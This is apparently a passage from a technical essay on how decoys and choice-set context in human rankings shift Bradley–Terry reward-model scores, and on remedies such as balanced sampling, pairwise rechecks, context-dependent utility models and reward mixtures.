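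Collecting both formats on the same prompts would distinguish the cases, provided that C is a flawed copy of A on only some prompts. That variation separates a decoy effect from reading load. With one verdict per rater, a study needs about 420 raters per format for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 60% to 69%. It would need about 2,400 per format to detect the drop to 56%, so it could easily miss fatigue of this size.

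## How a shifted ranking reaches the reward, and what reduces it

A decoy matters to a developer only if it changes the reward model's scores. Suppose raters who see only responses A and B split evenly, but A wins 60% of the time when raters also see a decoy, a flawed copy of A. Rank breaking keeps the result for A and B but drops the information about which other responses the rater saw, so the training data pool comparisons made with and without the decoy. If half the choice sets contain the decoy, A wins 55% of the pooled comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model converts this into a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 instead of zero.

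| Sets with a decoy for A | Sets with a decoy for B | A's pooled win rate | Score gap, A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 10% | 54% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0% | 51% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The gap is about 0.4 times the difference between the first two columns. Even very common decoys do no harm on average if they favour A and B equally often.

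Here, A and B are kinds of response. The reward model learns the gap between them through features that responses like A share, such as length or one source model's style, and applies it to every new response with those features.

Training on the scores can enlarge the shift. At the optimum of the usual objective, the ratio of A to B in the language model's output grows by a factor of $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the language model starts out producing A and B equally often, a gap of 0.20 leads to 55% A when $\beta$ is 1 and 88% A when $\beta$ is 0.1. A gap of 0.04 leads to 60% A when $\beta$ is 0.1. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) points out that optimization can favour the responses that a preference model overvalues, so it amplifies errors instead of averaging over them.

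### Which response gets the decoy

The problem is worst when a developer fills every choice set from the same models. Suppose each set has an answer from a large model, one from a smaller model in the same family and one from a competitor. The smaller model tends to write an answer similar to the large model's but weaker, so the large model often has a decoy and the competitor never does, even if the order on the screen is shuffled.

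Drawing models at random helps only if the pool is balanced. Suppose the pool has six models, including the large model, its sibling and the competitor, and each set contains three. In sets with both the large model and the competitor, the sibling fills the third place a quarter of the time. If the sibling always acts as a decoy, the large model wins 52.5% of its comparisons with the equally good competitor, a reward gap of 0.10. Adding a smaller sibling of the competitor to the pool would bring the expected gap to zero.

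MultiPref has this kind of balance for pairs. According to Bakshi and colleagues, each of the 21 possible pairings of its six models, including each model with itself, appears about 500 times. Balancing sets of three different models from the same six would need 20 combinations.

Sampling every response from one language model doesn't guarantee balance either. Suppose 80% of its answers are long and 20% are short, and a set contains one of each plus a third response. If a quarter of third responses are clearly worse versions of the answer they resemble, the long answer has a decoy in 20% of sets and the short one in 5%. The resulting gap is only 0.06, but it favours the kind of answer the model already gives most often.

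Balanced decoys also leave a small distortion when one response is better. If A beats B 80% of the time as a pair, and decoys move the log-odds up or down by 0.41 equally often, A's pooled win rate is 79.2%, and the fitted log-odds gap is 1.34 instead of 1.39. Random contexts shrink real differences slightly but don't reverse them.

### More rankings from the same mixture

A 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.20 runs from about −0.19 to 0.59 with 100 independent verdicts, and from 0.16 to 0.24 with 10,000. More data make the estimate more precise, but it converges on the average over the mixture of choice sets, not on zero.

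Bakshi and colleagues found a similar limit in a simulation of votes from Chatbot Arena, although the cause is different because Arena shows only two answers at a time. Human votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive, on the log-odds scale, as their Bradley–Terry scores predicted. In the simulation, a laboratory wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. It can spread its votes over comparisons with unrelated models and infer the answer from the scores, or use them all to compare the two versions directly.

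| Votes for the new version | Typical error, inferred from other opponents | Typical error, direct comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 300 | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 3,000 | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |

The inferred estimate has a bias of about 2.5 points at every budget. The simulation assumes the fitted multipliers are correct, so it illustrates the size of the problem but doesn't add evidence that the problem exists.

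Long lists make a shift harder to average out, because the same decoy affects many pairs. In a ranking of nine, a decoy for A can move A's position against all seven of the other responses. If A would otherwise win half of those comparisons and now wins 60%, it gains 0.7 wins on average from one task, always in A's favor. Pairs from one ranking are correlated even without a decoy, and the decoy adds an error that they share. Deleting the decoy from the ranking afterwards doesn't remove the shift, because the rater had already seen the decoy when she ordered the other responses.

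### Removing responses before raters see them

A filter has to run before collection, and it should treat near-duplicates and hopeless responses differently.

Near-duplicates do the most damage when raters name only a favourite or when developers fit whole rankings with Plackett–Luce. Exact copies are the simplest case. Bakshi and colleagues found 25 choice sets in PRISM where Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1 had given identical text. For looser duplicates, the benefit of filtering is uncertain. PRISM drew its models at random, so the researchers could compare sets with and without a relative of a given model. Including another version of the same model raised the log-odds that raters preferred an unrelated answer to that model's answer by an estimated 0.17, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.39. The estimate was −0.03 for models of different sizes and 0.04 for other models from the same laboratory.

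Filtering also discards information that training needs. A language model in training has to choose among its own samples, which are often near-duplicates. The simulation above suggests that direct comparisons are the best way to learn how people rank them. Developers could therefore show raters similar responses in separate pairwise comparisons. For data they have already collected, they could instead use Procaccia and colleagues' clone-robust weighting.

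Removing a garbled response that loses 98% of its comparisons sacrifices little precision. The information in a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so a 98–2 comparison carries about a thirteenth as much as an even one. Removing the response also guards against range effects and gives raters less to read. The reward model still needs some examples of terrible responses, which can come from pairwise comparisons. Without them, it may give high scores to text it was never trained to score low. Using an earlier reward model as the filter would pass that model's errors on to the new data.

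### Checking lists against pairs

Asking a second rater to recheck close ranks as pairs can create a bias where there was none. Suppose C is a flawed copy of A. Half the raters rank A, C, B and the other half rank B, A, C, so A and B each win half of their comparisons. A and B are adjacent only in the second order. If a different rater rechecks every adjacent pair and her verdict replaces the original, half of B's wins become wins for A, while nobody rechecks A's wins. A's win rate against B rises from 50% to 75%, a gap of 1.10 in the scores, even though C has not influenced any rater's judgment.

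Keeping both verdicts avoids this bias in the example, but it also keeps any shift in the original lists. A better rule is to choose the pairs before anyone ranks the responses, for instance those with the closest scores from the current reward model, and to replace the list verdicts with the pair verdicts. If the collector replaces a random half of the list verdicts on A and B, the gap of 0.20 falls to 0.10. The amount of reading rises quickly, though. Rechecking three pairs from a ranking of four brings the total to 10 responses read, no fewer than sorting the four by pairs from the start.

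Developers can also train on lists and hold out a test set of prompts for which raters compare only pairs. They should compare predicted and observed win rates instead of measuring accuracy, because when raters split evenly, any reward model is right half the time. In the main example, the reward model predicts that A wins 55% of comparisons, but raters who see only pairs would choose A 50% of the time. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 780 pair verdicts, each from a different rater.

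In the Arena data, such a check found that Bradley–Terry predictions for held-out votes between related models were too close to even. The actual log-odds were 1.09 times the predicted ones (interval 1.06 to 1.14). Bakshi and colleagues then added six parameters that depend on how closely two models are related. This reduced the prediction loss over all votes by about 0.1%, mostly by predicting ties better. When they froze the correction and applied it to a later set of votes, they could not establish that it improved predictions of which model wins.

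They also ran a test on 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, which are closer to reward modelling. Comparisons between two samples from one model appeared 1.17 times as decisive as comparisons between a human summary and a model's. In the training split alone the ratio was 1.02, and the researchers call the test inconclusive.

When list rankings disagree with pairwise comparisons, the lists aren't always wrong, because raters may have learned something from a third response, as with the ulcer warning.

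### Adding context to the model

Another approach is to record the choice set and let the model account for it. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023) do this in *Learning Rich Rankings* with the context-dependent utility model. The probability of choosing $x$ from a set $S$ is

$$P(x\mid S)=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_{z\in S\setminus x}u_{xz}\right)}{\sum_{y\in S}\exp\left(\sum_{z\in S\setminus y}u_{yz}\right)}$$

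Here $u_{xz}$ is how much the presence of $z$ adds to the appeal of $x$. If each $z$ changes the appeal of all the other responses equally, the formula reduces to the ordinary model with one score per response.

To represent the decoy, let C add 0.41 to A, let A subtract 3 from C, and set all other effects to zero. With only A and B in the set, each gets 50%. With C present, A gets 59%, B gets 39% and C gets 2%. A's share has risen, which violates regularity, so no model with fixed scores could produce these figures. The formula also fits the pet example. If "cat" and "feline" each subtract 0.69 from the other and all other effects are zero, every pair splits evenly, and in the full set "cat" and "feline" get 1/4 each and the third option gets 1/2.

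For rankings, Seshadri and colleagues apply the formula from the top down, as Plackett–Luce does. They compared it with Plackett–Luce on held-out data. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood per ranking, where lower is better.

| Data | Plackett–Luce | With context terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi preferences | 14.24 | 13.47 |
| Votes in Dublin North | 8.36 | 7.59 |
| NASCAR races | 113.0 | 102.6 |
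| Search engine results | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| PREF-SOC, a mixed collection | 5.52 | 5.54 |

The sushi figures mean that a typical held-out ranking became about 2.2 times as probable. But better fit isn't evidence that the options influenced each other. In the elections, the context terms barely improved predictions of first choices and helped mainly with the next few. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that many voters rank the candidates of one party and then stop. If so, a voter's first choice helps predict her next ones because it reveals her party, which is a difference between voters rather than a choice-set effect.

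The model also needs a lot of data. Unless it compresses them, it has a separate parameter for every ordered pair of responses, or 12 for a set of four. Choices from all the sets of two different sizes, such as the full set of four and its four triples, are sufficient to estimate these parameters. The later choices in a ranking are a poor substitute for choices from the smaller sets, because raters can still see the responses they already picked. Since most prompts get one list, a reward model would also have to compute the context terms from the text of the responses.

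The closest test on language models used choices with a right answer instead of human preferences. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, trained a small Qwen model to select tools, functions and web page elements. One version scored each candidate alone, and another let the candidates' representations interact before scoring them. With scoring modules of the same size, letting candidates interact changed overall accuracy on the five benchmarks by between −2.6 and +2.2 points. But scoring each candidate alone can't solve every task. If the task is to choose the median fee, the right answer among 10, 20 and 30 is 20, but replacing 30 with 5 makes it 10. Models that read all the candidates together learned this kind of dependence when their training included such examples.

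None of these works fits context terms to human rankings of language-model responses, so the gain from doing so has not been measured. Other extensions of Bradley–Terry address different failures. For example, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a cyclic part to the model to handle preferences that form cycles.

### Choosing a reference set

Training usually requires a score for one response alone, so even with a perfect context model, someone has to decide which context the score should reflect. In the decoy example, A scores the same as B when only those two appear, and 0.41 higher than B when C is also present. If D is a decoy for B, A scores 0.41 lower than B when D is present. All three differences can be estimated from the data, but someone still has to choose which one to use for training the language model.

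The simplest standard is pairs, which give A and B equal rewards. Another option is to average over the sets that the language model would produce, but then the reward changes as the language model changes, and common answers keep the advantage of having more decoys.

A third option is to compare each candidate with one fixed reference response, as in the algorithm by Wang and colleagues, where a candidate's win rate against the reference determines its reward. Under Bradley–Terry, the choice of reference doesn't affect the gap between two candidates, but it does when raters disagree in ways the model can't represent. Suppose A and B each beat the other half the time, and the reference is a flawed copy of A that loses to A 95% of the time and to B half the time. A then gets a log-odds score of 2.94 and B gets 0. With a flawed copy of B as the reference, the scores are reversed.

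### Mixtures of raters

If near-duplicates and disagreement among raters cause the shift, and decoys do not, several reward functions may do better than one. Suppose 60% of raters prefer long answers and 40% prefer short ones. A mixture of two reward functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 predicts that the short answer gets 40% of first choices, however many copies of the long answer the set contains. A single Plackett–Luce reward function fitted to the raters' pairwise choices predicts that the short answer's share falls to 25% when the set contains two copies of the long answer.

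A mixture of fixed preferences can't represent the attraction effect, because it never violates regularity. Context terms can represent both problems but may not distinguish between them, as the election data suggest.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train such mixtures without knowing which rater gave which verdict. They call a mixture pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the weight of the reward functions that prefer one response equals the share of raters who prefer it. They train one reward model on the vote shares, then train each new one on the remaining errors and adjust the weights after each addition.

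They tested this on four preference datasets, three with human raters and one with model-based scores. In many cases, a mixture of two to four reward models matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single deterministic reward model could, and the gains tapered off at around six. This comparison favors the mixture because a deterministic model predicts that the majority's choice always wins, so its squared error on a 60–40 split is at least 0.16. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model predicts probabilities and could match that split exactly, so beating the deterministic limit doesn't show that a mixture is better than the reward models developers already use.

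Each reward function in the mixture can score a response on its own, so it needs no reference set. But Halpern and colleagues train a separate language model on each reward function, and the developer must then choose how to use these models. The system can show several answers, merge them, pick the model that suits the user, or pick a model at random according to the mixture weights.

Pairwise data can't determine the mixture, just as it can't determine the correlated probit model. Halpern and colleagues state that representing choices from larger sets would require rankings or best-of-several choices.

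Cherapanamjeri and colleagues measured how much such data help on films, jokes and sushi. Each model predicted the order of two items from a person's ranking of four others. On one set of sushi rankings, their correlated model was right 68% of the time when trained on best-of-three choices, against 66% for a standard model that assumes IIA. The two models performed about equally on most of the film data. When trained only on pairs, the correlated model usually did worse than the standard one, by up to five percentage points on Netflix ratings.
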